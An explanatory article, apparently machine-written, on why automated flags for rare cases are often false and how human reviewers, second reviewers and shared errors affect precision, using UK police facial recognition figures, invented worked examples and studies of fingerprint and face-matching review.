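# Human review of automated flags when most flags are false

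## Why are most automated flags false when the thing sought is rare?

Human review of automated flags is the practice of having a person check a flag before an institution acts on it. A flag is an automated system's signal that a person, record or image may be a case of the thing sought. Welfare agencies use these systems to look for fraud in benefit claims, police forces to compare the faces of passers-by with photographs of people they want to find, universities to check essays for machine-written text, and hospitals to mark scans for possible tumours. The organisation that uses the system is the institution. The system often comes from an outside company, the vendor. The reviewer is the institution's employee who examines a flag and decides what follows from it. A reviewer can uphold a flag, accepting it as true, or clear it, dismissing it as false.

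Reviewers have the most errors to correct when the thing sought is rare. If a system wrongly flags one in every hundred innocent people and hardly anyone in the crowd is guilty, the innocent people it flags can far outnumber all the guilty. People often underrate this effect, but they also overstate it. A search for something rare need not turn up mostly false flags, as police figures from London show.

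### How a score becomes a flag

Most flagging systems compute a score for each case and flag the cases that score above a threshold someone has chosen. Live facial recognition, which British police use in shopping streets and stations, is a convenient example because the forces publish how they run it. Cameras film everyone who walks through a marked zone. Software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist, a file of photographs of people the force is looking for. Each comparison produces a similarity score. Under Surrey Police's *Policy for the overt deployment of live facial recognition technology*, a score above the threshold triggers an alert, the police word for a flag.

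The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, set their threshold at 0.64 for a trial at London stations in 2026. The score measures how alike two images are, so 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the person on camera is the person in the photograph. The chance that an alert is true also depends on how many people on the watchlist are likely to be in the station that day, which the score does not reflect.

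Some automated systems decide what happens after a flag, while others only advise a person. A bank's fraud filter decides when it blocks a card payment on the spot. Police facial recognition only advises. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) rules out any action based on an alert alone. A trained member of staff sees the camera image beside the watchlist photograph and chooses whether anyone should approach the person. The arithmetic of false flags is the same in both kinds of system, but when the system decides, every false flag affects an innocent person without a reviewer seeing it first.

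That protects people, but only partly. In February 2024, cameras used by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) wrongly matched Shaun Thompson. He showed officers his identity documents, but they still held him for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints, according to the South East Londoner.

### A million people, a hundred of them guilty

Four numbers describe how such a system performs, and much of the confusion about flags comes from mixing them up.

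The base rate is the share of everything screened that really is a case of the thing sought. It depends on the population being screened, so improving the software does not change it. The hit rate, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the system flags. The false-alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are true. Hit rate and precision are easy to confuse because both count the real cases flagged, but the hit rate divides that count by all real cases, while precision divides it by all flags.

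An invented example shows how far precision, the share of flags that are true, can fall below the hit rate. An institution screens a million people, of whom 100 are guilty, so the base rate is one in 10,000. Its system has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 guilty people and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people. Of these 10,089 flags, 90 are true, so precision is about 0.9%, or one true flag in 112.

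The software is working as it should. It gave the right result for 989,991 of the million people, so the vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. But a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.99% of them, so high accuracy doesn't show that a system is useful. The flags here are useful because they narrow the search. A flag raises the chance that a person is guilty from one in 10,000 to one in 112, and the institution can search 10,089 people instead of a million while keeping nine-tenths of the guilty. Treating any one of those flags as an accusation is a mistake, however, because the person flagged is very probably innocent.

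### Bayes' rule

The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule, which states how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. It is simplest in odds. Odds compare the number of guilty people with the number of innocent ones, so in the example they start at 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The rule is then:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

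The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a positive result should shift the odds. Here it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Multiplying the prior odds by 90 gives 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. One guilty person for every 111 innocent ones is the same as the earlier figure of one in 112.

The number of true flags is the number of guilty people times the hit rate, and the number of false flags is the number of innocent people times the false-alarm rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a flag is true, which equal the ratio of guilty to innocent people times the likelihood ratio (the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate). A second, independent test would multiply these odds by its own likelihood ratio, and a human reviewer is in effect such a test.

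The formula also shows that improving the system's precision depends almost entirely on lowering the false-alarm rate. If the system caught all 100 guilty people, the likelihood ratio and the number of true flags would each rise from 90 to 100, but precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1%, because there would still be 9,999 false flags. The likelihood ratio would have to reach 9,999 for a flagged person to be as likely guilty as innocent, and with a false-alarm rate of 1% it can never exceed 100.

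### What a higher threshold buys and costs

Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, because only the most suspicious scores then produce a flag. But the system also misses the guilty people whose scores are middling. The table below continues the example with invented rates for three stricter thresholds.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Guilty people missed | Precision |
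|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 10 | 0.9% |
| Higher | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | about 1,000 | 20 | 7% |
| Higher still | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | about 100 | 40 | 38% |
| Highest | 40% | 0.001% | 40 | about 10 | 60 | 80% |

At the strictest setting, four flags in five are true, but the system misses 60 of the 100 people it is meant to find. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a false flag harms an innocent person and how much a missed case harms everyone else. A hospital looking for cancer and a shop looking for a known thief should not use the same setting. How many true cases a real system misses in order to avoid false flags depends on how well its scores separate the two, which someone has to measure because arithmetic alone can't determine it.

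The missed cases that a higher threshold causes are also harder to see than the false flags it prevents. A false flag tends to come to light because somebody protests or the reviewer finds the mistake, but a missed case leaves no trace. The College of Policing, which issues national guidance to forces in England and Wales, lists the height of the threshold among the causes of missed alerts, but a count of alerts doesn't show how many wanted people walked past undetected. To measure the hit rate, a force has to run an experiment. *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, a British government policy, describes one in which testers add known people to the watchlist, have them walk through the zone, and compare the number of times they pass with the number of alerts.

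A small change in the threshold can greatly change the rate of false alerts. Tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory suggested that the Met would get about one false alert for every 6,000 faces at the software's default threshold of 0.6, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. The Met typically runs the system at 0.64, and over a recent year it recorded about one false alert for every 315,000 faces, a rate roughly fifty times lower. The comparison is rough because the first rate is an estimate from tests and the second is a count from use on the street, and the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

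### A low base rate is not enough

The million-person example does not show that searching for something rare always produces mostly false flags, though many popular accounts of the subject end with roughly that conclusion.

False flags outnumber true ones when the false-alarm rate times the number of innocent people is greater than the hit rate times the number of guilty people. When the guilty are rare, most flags are false if the false-alarm rate is greater than the base rate times the hit rate. In the example, the break-even point is a false-alarm rate of about one in 11,000. The invented system's rate of one in 100 is far higher, so most of its flags are false. A low base rate alone does not make most flags false, however. With the same hit rate and the same 100 guilty people, a system with one false alarm per million innocent people would produce 90 true flags and one false one.

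The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition figures show that most flags can be true even when the thing sought is rare. In the year to September 2025, the Met's cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten were known to be false. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the Met's report, puts the false-alert rate at 0.0003% and adds that officers stopped six of the ten people, each for under five minutes, and did not stop the other four. If the remaining 2,067 alerts were all correct, about one face in 1,500 belonged to somebody on the watchlist and was recognised. False alerts were about 200 times rarer than that, so 99.5% of the alerts were true in the Met's sense.

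At the invented system's false-alarm rate of 1%, the same crowd would have given the Met more than 31,000 false alerts alongside its 2,067 true ones. The College of Policing advises that the rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. At exactly 0.1%, there would have been about 3,150 false alerts, or three in every five alerts, so a force could follow national guidance and still have mostly false flags. In 2020, 87.5% of the Met's alerts were false, according to the South East Londoner, which used the force's deployment records.

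### The same error rate, and no true alerts

By June 2026, the British Transport Police's facial recognition trial had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Carter's *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (2026) gives figures for the full six months, from February to July. The force scanned more than half a million faces over 18 deployments, at a cost of £320,786 for equipment hire and staffing, and the false alert was still the only one. The force has since extended the trial to November 2026 and expanded it to Underground stations.

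The railway police use an NEC algorithm that the National Physical Laboratory tested for the Met, and they run it at 0.64, the Met's usual setting, so worse software does not explain why their precision was 0% when it was 99.5% in another place. A spokesperson told Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, that the force had chosen a "deliberately high threshold". The threshold may be high compared with the default, but the Met usually uses the same one. The best comparison is a Met pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, because it was nearly the same size. The Croydon figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

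| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Arrests through the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, all sites, year to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 10 | about 315,000 | 962 |
| Met, Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | over 470,000 | 173 |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | over 500,000 | 0 |

The two false-alarm rates appear about equal, though there are too few events to be sure. At the Met's rate, half a million faces should produce one or two false alerts, and the transport police had one. With only one event, the transport police's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 20 million faces to one in 90,000.

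The number of true alerts differs. If people on the watchlist had turned up and set off alerts as often as they did for the Met, the trial would have produced about 330 true alerts, but it produced none. The most likely reason is the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists between about 15,000 and 19,000 people on the watchlist at each deployment. The British Transport Police describe a typical list of several hundred to a few thousand, and during the pilot they included only people of interest to their own force and used only their own custody photographs. When the list is short and the people on it may not take a train from Euston that day, the base rate is very low.

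Two further facts fit that explanation. The spokesperson told Jaffer that officers at the trial arrested four people wanted by other forces, whom they had identified by other means. So wanted people were passing through the stations, but they were on other forces' lists. The Met also found people on its own list around the same railway hubs. In a five-hour deployment at King's Cross station in April 2026, with 17,798 people on the list, its cameras scanned about 26,000 faces and gave seven true alerts and one false one. At London Bridge in July, they scanned about 28,000 faces and gave seven confirmed true alerts and one unconfirmed alert.

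The published numbers cannot rule out another explanation, that people on the transport police's watchlist did walk past and the cameras missed them. The force had to mount its cameras in station concourses because its officers could not use vans there, and its own policy warns that the software can miss more true matches in a busy zone. The number of alerts alone cannot show whether almost no listed people walked past or the software missed almost all who did. A test with known people on the watchlist would distinguish the two. Until someone publishes such a test from the concourses, the short watchlist is the better guess, since it would lower the number of true alerts even with perfect cameras.

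The transport trial raised only one false flag in six months, so it is a poor example of a system that floods its users with them. The stronger complaint is that it cost £320,786 and caught nobody. Fraser Sampson, formerly the UK's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, made roughly that point to the press: "Success for the police trying to catch people means people being caught." *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) also treats the lack of arrests as the weakness. Low precision and low yield often occur together when the base rate is very low, but they are separate faults, because reviewers can reject false flags while they can do nothing about wanted people who never appear.

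An institution can also partly control the base rate. The Met sends its cameras to places with high recorded crime, and 61% of the offences behind the Croydon arrests had taken place in Croydon. In the invented example, if the institution can identify a group of 10,000 people that contains 50 of the 100 guilty, and screens only that group, the unchanged system gives 45 true flags and about 100 false ones. Precision rises from under 1% to 31%, but the other 50 guilty people are never screened.

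### What a "true" alert is true of

Critics of the Met have a good objection to its 99.5% figure. An alert counts as true when the person on camera is the person in the watchlist photograph, even if the police have no reason to arrest that person. On the day the annual figures came out, Big Brother Watch (2025) said that "the majority of people flagged by facial recognition were not wanted for arrest."

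The Met's own figures support this, with 962 arrests reported against 2,077 alerts, or 46%. Many of the other alerts result from how the force builds its watchlists, which include people the courts have released under conditions, such as registered sex offenders. Officers stop them to check whether they are complying. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders for this reason and found three in breach. The alerts behind those stops may all have identified the right person, but only one in ten led officers to an offence. Some days in the 2026 record show a similar pattern. Outside Tooting Broadway station in March, the cameras gave 15 confirmed true alerts, and officers made two arrests, recorded one other outcome, and took no action in 12 cases.

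The Met regards such checks as part of the purpose, and it is entitled to count a correct identification as correct. But precision is meaningful only once someone has defined what is being sought. The Met's precision is 99.5% if the target is "a person on our list", but under half if it is "a person we should arrest", for which the base rate is also lower. A vendor or an institution will naturally quote the higher figure.

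The count of false alerts is also uncertain, because an alert is "known false" only if somebody found the mistake. The Met's 2026 record separately lists alerts counted as true that officers did not confirm. Most deployments had none, and the rest had one or two. On Tottenham Court Road in February, two of 13 alerts were in this category. If some of these alerts were false, the false-alarm rate is higher than the official one, though it would take a great many to make a substantial difference.

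One overall rate does not describe everyone's risk. Eight of the ten people the system falsely matched in the year to September 2025 were black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalances were not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten cases are indeed too few to settle the matter. The proper comparison is with the share of black people among the faces scanned, which depends on where the force parks its vans and probably differs from their share of London's population. A group with a higher false-alarm rate will have lower precision among its flags even if it contains as many wanted people as any other group.

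### Why people misread flags

In the invented example, a flagged person has a 0.9% chance of being guilty. Most people would think guilt very probable if told that the system catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags only 1% of the innocent. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, which means judging a case by the evidence at hand and giving too little or no weight to how common such cases are. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first described it.

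In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues describe two ways people neglect the base rate. Some people start by treating guilt and innocence as equally likely. A likelihood ratio of 90 then makes the flagged person 98.9% likely to be guilty, and the answer feels right because the rest of the calculation is sound. Others mistake the chance that a guilty person is flagged, which is 90%, for the chance that a flagged person is guilty. People who learn that their evidence is unreliable become less confident, but their estimates do not move towards the base rate as they should.

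Even trained professionals can overestimate the chance that a positive result is correct. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978), in *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a 5% false-alarm rate. They had to estimate the chance that a patient who tested positive had the disease, knowing nothing else about the patient. Eleven of the 60 gave the correct answer, about 2%, while the most common answer was 95%.

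The problem is much easier to understand when it is stated in numbers of people instead of percentages. If one of 1,000 patients has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the other 999 also test positive, then only about one in 51 positive results is true. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors diagnostic problems in both forms. The doctors reasoned correctly in 10% of cases with percentages and 46% with whole numbers, so more than half of their answers were still wrong with the easier form.

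It is less clear whether the same change would help a reviewer with a queue of flags, because answering a written problem about a test is a different task from looking at one particular face or claim with a warning attached. Mikhaylova and colleagues think the two are connected. They argue that people who accept a computer's suggestion without looking further are often neglecting the base rate, because they take the system's hit rate as the probability that it is right in the case before them. They propose a screen that asks the user to estimate the probability first, then shows the system's suggestion and its error rates, and then computes the combined probability, with a slider for trying different base rates. The screen is a design for an experiment, and the link between accepting suggestions unchecked and neglecting the base rate has not yet been tested.

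## How much can a second look improve a flag?

A reviewer works as a second test, so Bayes' rule applies again when they uphold a flag:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of true flags upheld ÷ share of false flags upheld)

The ratio in brackets is the reviewer's likelihood ratio. In the invented example, the system produced 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones. Suppose a reviewer upholds 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. The odds that a flag is true then rise from 1:111 before review to about 1:12 once the reviewer upholds it. The reviewer upholds flags against 81 guilty people and about 1,000 innocent people.

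That reviewer has removed 90% of the system's false flags, and yet over 92% of the flags that remain are false.

### Errors removed and precision after review

In the example, staff correct 90% of the system's mistakes, but far fewer than 90% of the people they act against are guilty. The 90% is a share of the false flags, so it depends only on how the reviewer handles those flags, not on how many there are. Precision is the share of upheld flags that are true, so it also depends on how many false flags there were for each true one before review. In this case there were 111. Removing nine-tenths of them leaves about 11, and because the reviewer also clears one true flag in ten, about 12 false flags are upheld for each true one.

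For an innocent person who has been flagged, the share of errors removed is the chance that the reviewer will clear them. An official deciding whether to stop payments to all 1,081 people on the upheld list needs the precision, because about 12 of those people were wrongly flagged for every one correctly flagged. An institution that publishes only the share of errors removed will mislead most of its readers, even if the figure is correct.

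The same reviewer is far more reliable when clearing flags than when upholding them. Nine of the 9,008 flags the reviewer clears are true. Decisions to clear are therefore right 99.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for decisions to uphold. An institution could sensibly treat a clearance as final and an upheld flag as a reason to look further.

When most flags are already true, review can remove many more true flags than false ones. The Metropolitan Police's cameras gave about 2,067 true alerts and ten false ones in a year. A reviewer with the invented rates would again remove 90% of the false alerts, or nine of the ten, but would also clear 207 true ones. Precision would rise from 99.5% to 99.9%, with 23 wanted people cleared for each false alert removed.

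### How accurate the reviewer would have to be

Rearranging the formula shows that, to reach a chosen precision, a reviewer needs a likelihood ratio equal to the target odds multiplied by the number of false flags per true flag before review. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) derives the same bound for the risk scores American courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial, and points out that it applies equally to human judgement. The table uses a target precision of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, because Pollanen treats anything above 95% as roughly equivalent to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

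| Share of flags true before review | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% precision | Likelihood ratio needed for 95% precision | False flags a reviewer may uphold and still reach 95%, if they uphold 90% of true ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (the invented example) | 111 | about 2,100 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 10% | 9 | 171 | 1 in 190 |
| 25% | 3 | 57 | 1 in 63 |
| 50% | already there | 19 | 1 in 21 |
| 80% | already there | 4.8 | 1 in 5 |

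In the invented example, the reviewer could uphold only about four of the 9,999 false flags. For comparison, Pollanen calculates a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a commercial risk score, from the records of 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS rated 39.6% of the defendants whom police later re-arrested for violence as high risk, and 9.2% of the rest. Predicting violence is harder than checking a fact about the present, so reviewers of benefit claims or faces may well do better. But the example's ratio of 2,100 is nearly 500 times as high as that of COMPAS. A reviewer's ratio also varies. For face matches, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that people's success depends on the algorithm and how strictly its operator has configured it.

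Pollanen also proves that rescaling a score to make its stated probabilities more accurate leaves its likelihood ratio unchanged at every threshold. A reviewer who sees only the system's score faces the same limit. They can require a higher score, but that only raises the threshold, so to do better they need information that the score leaves out.

### A second reviewer who must agree

An institution can also ask for a second opinion and act only if both reviewers uphold the flag. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the AND rule. If the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and the two err independently, both will uphold about 73 true flags and 100 false ones. Precision rises from 7.5% to 42%.

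Two reviewers' errors are independent if, among the false flags, knowing that the first reviewer upheld a flag doesn't help predict whether the second will, and the same is true among the true flags. Two good reviewers will still agree often, because both usually judge flags correctly.

If reviewers' errors are independent, each further reviewer who confirms a flag multiplies the odds that it is true by 9 again. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, calculates how many positive results in a row are needed to reach a target precision by dividing the logarithm of the likelihood ratio needed by the logarithm of a single test's likelihood ratio. For the invented example, that is 7.65 divided by 2.20, or 3.5, so four reviewers would be enough for 95% precision. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that even a weak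 test for a rare disease gives a reliable diagnosis if doctors repeat it enough times, but this holds only while the repetitions remain independent.

### Errors that reviewers share

Reviewers who read the same file are unlikely to err independently. If two people share a name and date of birth, one person's wages may appear in the other's benefit record, and every reviewer will see what looks like undeclared income. Suppose 5% of the false flags, about 500, look genuine to anyone who reads the file. Each reviewer still upholds 10% of the false flags, but half of those are the same 500 for every reviewer.

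| Reviewers who must all agree | True flags upheld | False flags upheld, independent errors | Precision | False flags upheld, 5% look genuine to all | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 73 | 100 | 42% | 526 | 12.2% |
| 3 | 66 | 10 | 87% | 501 | 11.6% |
| 4 | 59 | 1 | 98% | 500 | 10.6% |

The 500 false flags remain no matter how many reviewers check them. Even if reviewers never cleared a true flag, precision could not exceed about 15% (90 true flags out of 590). With the losses of true flags shown in the table, precision peaks at two reviewers and then falls, because a third finds few removable false flags left but still clears true ones.

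Agreement among many people can therefore be weaker evidence than it seems. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models police line-ups in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. The model also includes biased line-ups, for instance ones where only the suspect fits the description, at which witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not the suspect is guilty. If one line-up in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. If one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three, because perfect agreement among that many fallible people suggests that the line-up was biased.

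The 5% in the example is invented, but real tests can share errors to about that degree. Fanshawe and colleagues analyse a stool blood test that doctors in Oxfordshire used on patients with possible bowel cancer. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive. If the errors had been independent, about 11 of those 129 would have tested positive again on a repeat test, but 63 did. Requiring two positive results raised precision only from 6.5% to 11%. The correlation between the two sets of errors for patients without cancer was 0.48, where 0 means independent and 1 means always wrong together. It is 0.47 in the invented example with 500 deceptive files.

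The second reviewer can be software, but software shares errors too. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of paired language models judging the same claims. Two reviewers with that correlation would both uphold about 325 of the false flags in the invented example, compared with 100 if their errors were independent. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, but the models still shared some errors. According to the paper, two checkers cannot both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, and unless their errors are negatively correlated, they cannot both be wrong less often than independence would predict. With the invented rates, two reviewers would therefore uphold between 100 and 1,000 false flags, a range too wide for planning unless someone measures how often their errors overlap.

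Measuring how often two readers make errors on the same cases takes a large sample. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes an audit for hospitals that want a language model as a second reader. Clinicians record a diagnosis before they see the model's answer, and the hospital then counts how often both were wrong. In the paper's worked example of 1,000 cases, clinicians err in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. Both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent. To pass the audit, the overlap must be no more than 1.2 times the independent rate. But joint errors are so rare that a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits of 20,000.

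### Rereading a file and gathering new evidence

In March 2004, the FBI searched its fingerprint database, which covered more than 47 million people, for the source of a print on a bag of detonators found near the site of the Madrid train bombings. The computer's list of candidates included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three experienced FBI examiners wrongly concluded that the print was his, and so did an expert chosen by Mayfield's lawyers. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reviewed the case in 2006 and found that as many as ten features of the print were consistent with the fingers of both Mayfield and the man who had left it.

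The watchdog found that the examiners should have noticed differences between the prints, but also that the computer search had made their task unusually hard. The software looks for the closest resemblances among millions of people, so it also turns up the wrong prints that an examiner could most easily mistake for the right one. One fingerprint specialist told the investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one had started with a computer search. That is one man's recollection, and it leaves out how many correct identifications started the same way. But any system that flags whatever most resembles its target will pass on the false cases that are hardest to tell from true ones, so tests of reviewers on ordinary cases can overstate how well they will do on flags. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease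 diagnosis* explains that when two tests are dependent, the second test's accuracy differs between the people the first test flagged and the people it did not.

The later FBI examiners also had reason to agree because they knew what the first had concluded. A panel of fingerprint experts convened by the FBI thought this had tainted their work. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that forensic laboratories should abandon checks in which the second examiner knows the first one's answer, because such checks tend to reinforce errors instead of catching them. An earlier answer can influence software just as strongly. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

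Hiding the first reviewer's answer is easy and removes that influence, but it doesn't help when the file itself would mislead each reviewer separately. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody by the time the FBI dropped its identification of him. It did so only after the Spanish police had named another man and FBI examiners could look at that man's prints, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011).

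The invented example shows why fresh evidence helped when rereading had not. After two reviewers have read the files, 73 true flags and 526 false ones remain, and nearly all the false ones are the 500 that look genuine. A third reader with the usual rates leaves 66 true and 501 false. Suppose the institution instead checks the flags against evidence from outside the file, such as a letter from an employer, and this check also confirms 90% of true flags and 10% of false ones, however genuine the file looks. That leaves 66 true flags and 53 false ones, raising precision to 55%. The new check is no more accurate than the third reader, but it does better because its errors fall on different people from those the earlier reviewers got wrong.

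For the same reason, Balayla advises following a positive result with a different test where one exists. New evidence can also be far stronger than any reading of a file. Somebody studying two blurred images cannot reach a likelihood ratio of 2,100, but an identity document or a bank record may come close to it, and some institutions include a check of that kind in their procedures.

### The true cases lost

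Each extra reviewer also wrongly clears some guilty people. Of the 100 guilty people in the invented example, the system misses ten. The first reviewer clears nine more, the second eight, the third seven and the fourth seven, after rounding. With independent errors, the four-reviewer procedure reaches 98% precision but finds only 59 of the 100. If every step must agree, the procedure can never find more true cases than its first step did. Shared errors reduce these losses a little, because if all the reviewers tend to clear the same true flags, the later reviewers see fewer true flags that they would clear.

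To recover lost cases, the institution would have to recheck the flags it has cleared. In the experiment behind *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, fingerprint examiners missed 8.8% of true matches, and the researchers estimated that a second examiner, working blind, would contradict 81% of those misses. The other 19% would pass the second check, about twice the share expected if the two examiners' errors were independent. Such a check takes a lot of work when cases are rare. In the invented example, a second reviewer would have to reread 9,008 cleared files to look for nine guilty people. With the usual rates and independent errors, the reviewer would recover eight of the nine but also uphold 900 more false flags.

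### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

So far the reviewer has read every flag, although the system's scores already separate likely cases from unlikely ones. The stricter thresholds in the earlier example divide the flags into four bands. The last two columns show the results when the usual reviewer reads each band.

| Score band | True flags | False flags | True flags upheld | False flags upheld |
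|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 8,999 | 9 | 900 |
| Lower middle | 20 | 900 | 18 | 90 |
| Upper middle | 20 | 90 | 18 | 9 |
| Highest | 40 | 10 | 36 | 1 |

Nine-tenths of the false flags that survive review come from the lowest band. If the institution cleared that band automatically and had one person review the other 1,080 flags, it would end up with 72 true flags and 100 false ones. Two independent reviewers working through all the flags get almost the same result, 73 true and 100 false, after about 11,170 readings. This assumes that the reviewer does equally well in every band. If the 500 deceptive files all have high scores, as look-alikes tend to, clearing the lowest band still saves labour but improves precision much less.

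*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds. The software rejects cases below the lower threshold and accepts those above the upper one, and people decide the cases in between. If the software gives a case a probability p of being true, its best guess will be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Review therefore helps most when p is 50% and hardly at all when p is near 0 or 100%.

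That reasoning depends on two assumptions, which Muric and Minton state. The first is that the scores are probabilities, so that 80% of the cases scored at 0.8 are true. Similarity scores in police facial recognition are not probabilities in this sense. The second is that reviewers never make mistakes. A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time reduces errors only for cases scored between 0.1 and 0.9, since the software's guess is better outside that range. If the goal is to reduce the number of errors, people should review only the two upper bands in the table. An institution that minds a missed case more than a false accusation may still want the lower middle band reviewed, where it would find 18 guilty people but also uphold flags against 90 innocent ones.

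Muric and Minton tried the method on their own record-matching software and calculated that sending under 3% of cases to people would give excellent results. But they had no correct answers to check against, so they had to take both assumptions for granted in the calculation.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 people recruited online on questions with known correct answers. The questions covered science, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. The model alone answered 68.9% correctly. Passing questions to people when the model had low confidence raised that to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones those were. On a set of questions where its confidence was lowest,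 the model scored 37.7% and unaided people scored 28.4%, so handing those questions over made the answers worse on average.

Online volunteers facing graduate-level science are a harsh test of the idea. A fraud investigator can phone an employer and get information about a borderline claim that the software lacks. But a low confidence score identifies cases that are hard for the software, and those may be just as hard for the staff. To find out, an institution has to have its reviewers and its software decide the same sample of borderline cases separately, then establish which was right.

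## Can reviewers tell a false flag from a true one?

The reviewer in the invented example upholds 90% of true flags and 10% of false ones. Ordinary people do worse when they check face matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, 801 untrained volunteers compared pairs of faces that commercial software had matched. They accepted 67% of the genuine matches, 8.5% of the false matches that the software makes at the study's loosest setting, and 21% of the false matches it still makes at the strictest.

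### Face pairs that software got wrong

The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on sharp, passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people and selected pairs of different people whom an algorithm had matched as the same person. Each volunteer then judged 12 pairs on a tablet, nine of them false matches and three genuine. The volunteers had no time limit and did not know the algorithm's decisions, so the results measure how well people judge such pairs without a machine's influence.

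The volunteers' likelihood ratio was about 8 at the loosest setting and about 3 at the strictest. In the invented example, a reviewer with either ratio would uphold 60 of the 90 true flags and clear 30 guilty people. With a ratio of 8, the reviewer would also uphold 850 of the 9,999 false flags, for a precision of 6.6%. With a ratio of 3, the reviewer would uphold 2,100 false flags, and precision would be 2.8%.

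The same volunteers would probably do better on a typical batch of flags, because the researchers gave them the hardest cases of both kinds. At each setting, the researchers chose the false matches with the highest similarity scores, and they chose the genuine matches with the lowest scores above the strictest setting. Outside the laboratory, street cameras would make the task harder because they take worse pictures, and so would a database of millions, which contains closer look-alikes than a collection of 2,100 people. The ratios are therefore a lower bound for sharp photographs from a small collection, but not for faces filmed in a station.

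### Why stricter software leaves harder errors

A higher threshold first removes the false matches with the lowest similarity scores, which are often pairs that anyone could see are different people, and leaves the look-alikes. People also judge by resemblance, so the pairs that strict software wrongly matches tend to fool them too. In the study, volunteers' scores for telling genuine matches from false ones fell from 1.81 at the loosest setting to 1.24 at the strictest, on a scale where zero means guessing. For comparison, people score between 1.64 and 1.75 on a standard face-matching test whose makers used human judges to pick difficult pairs.

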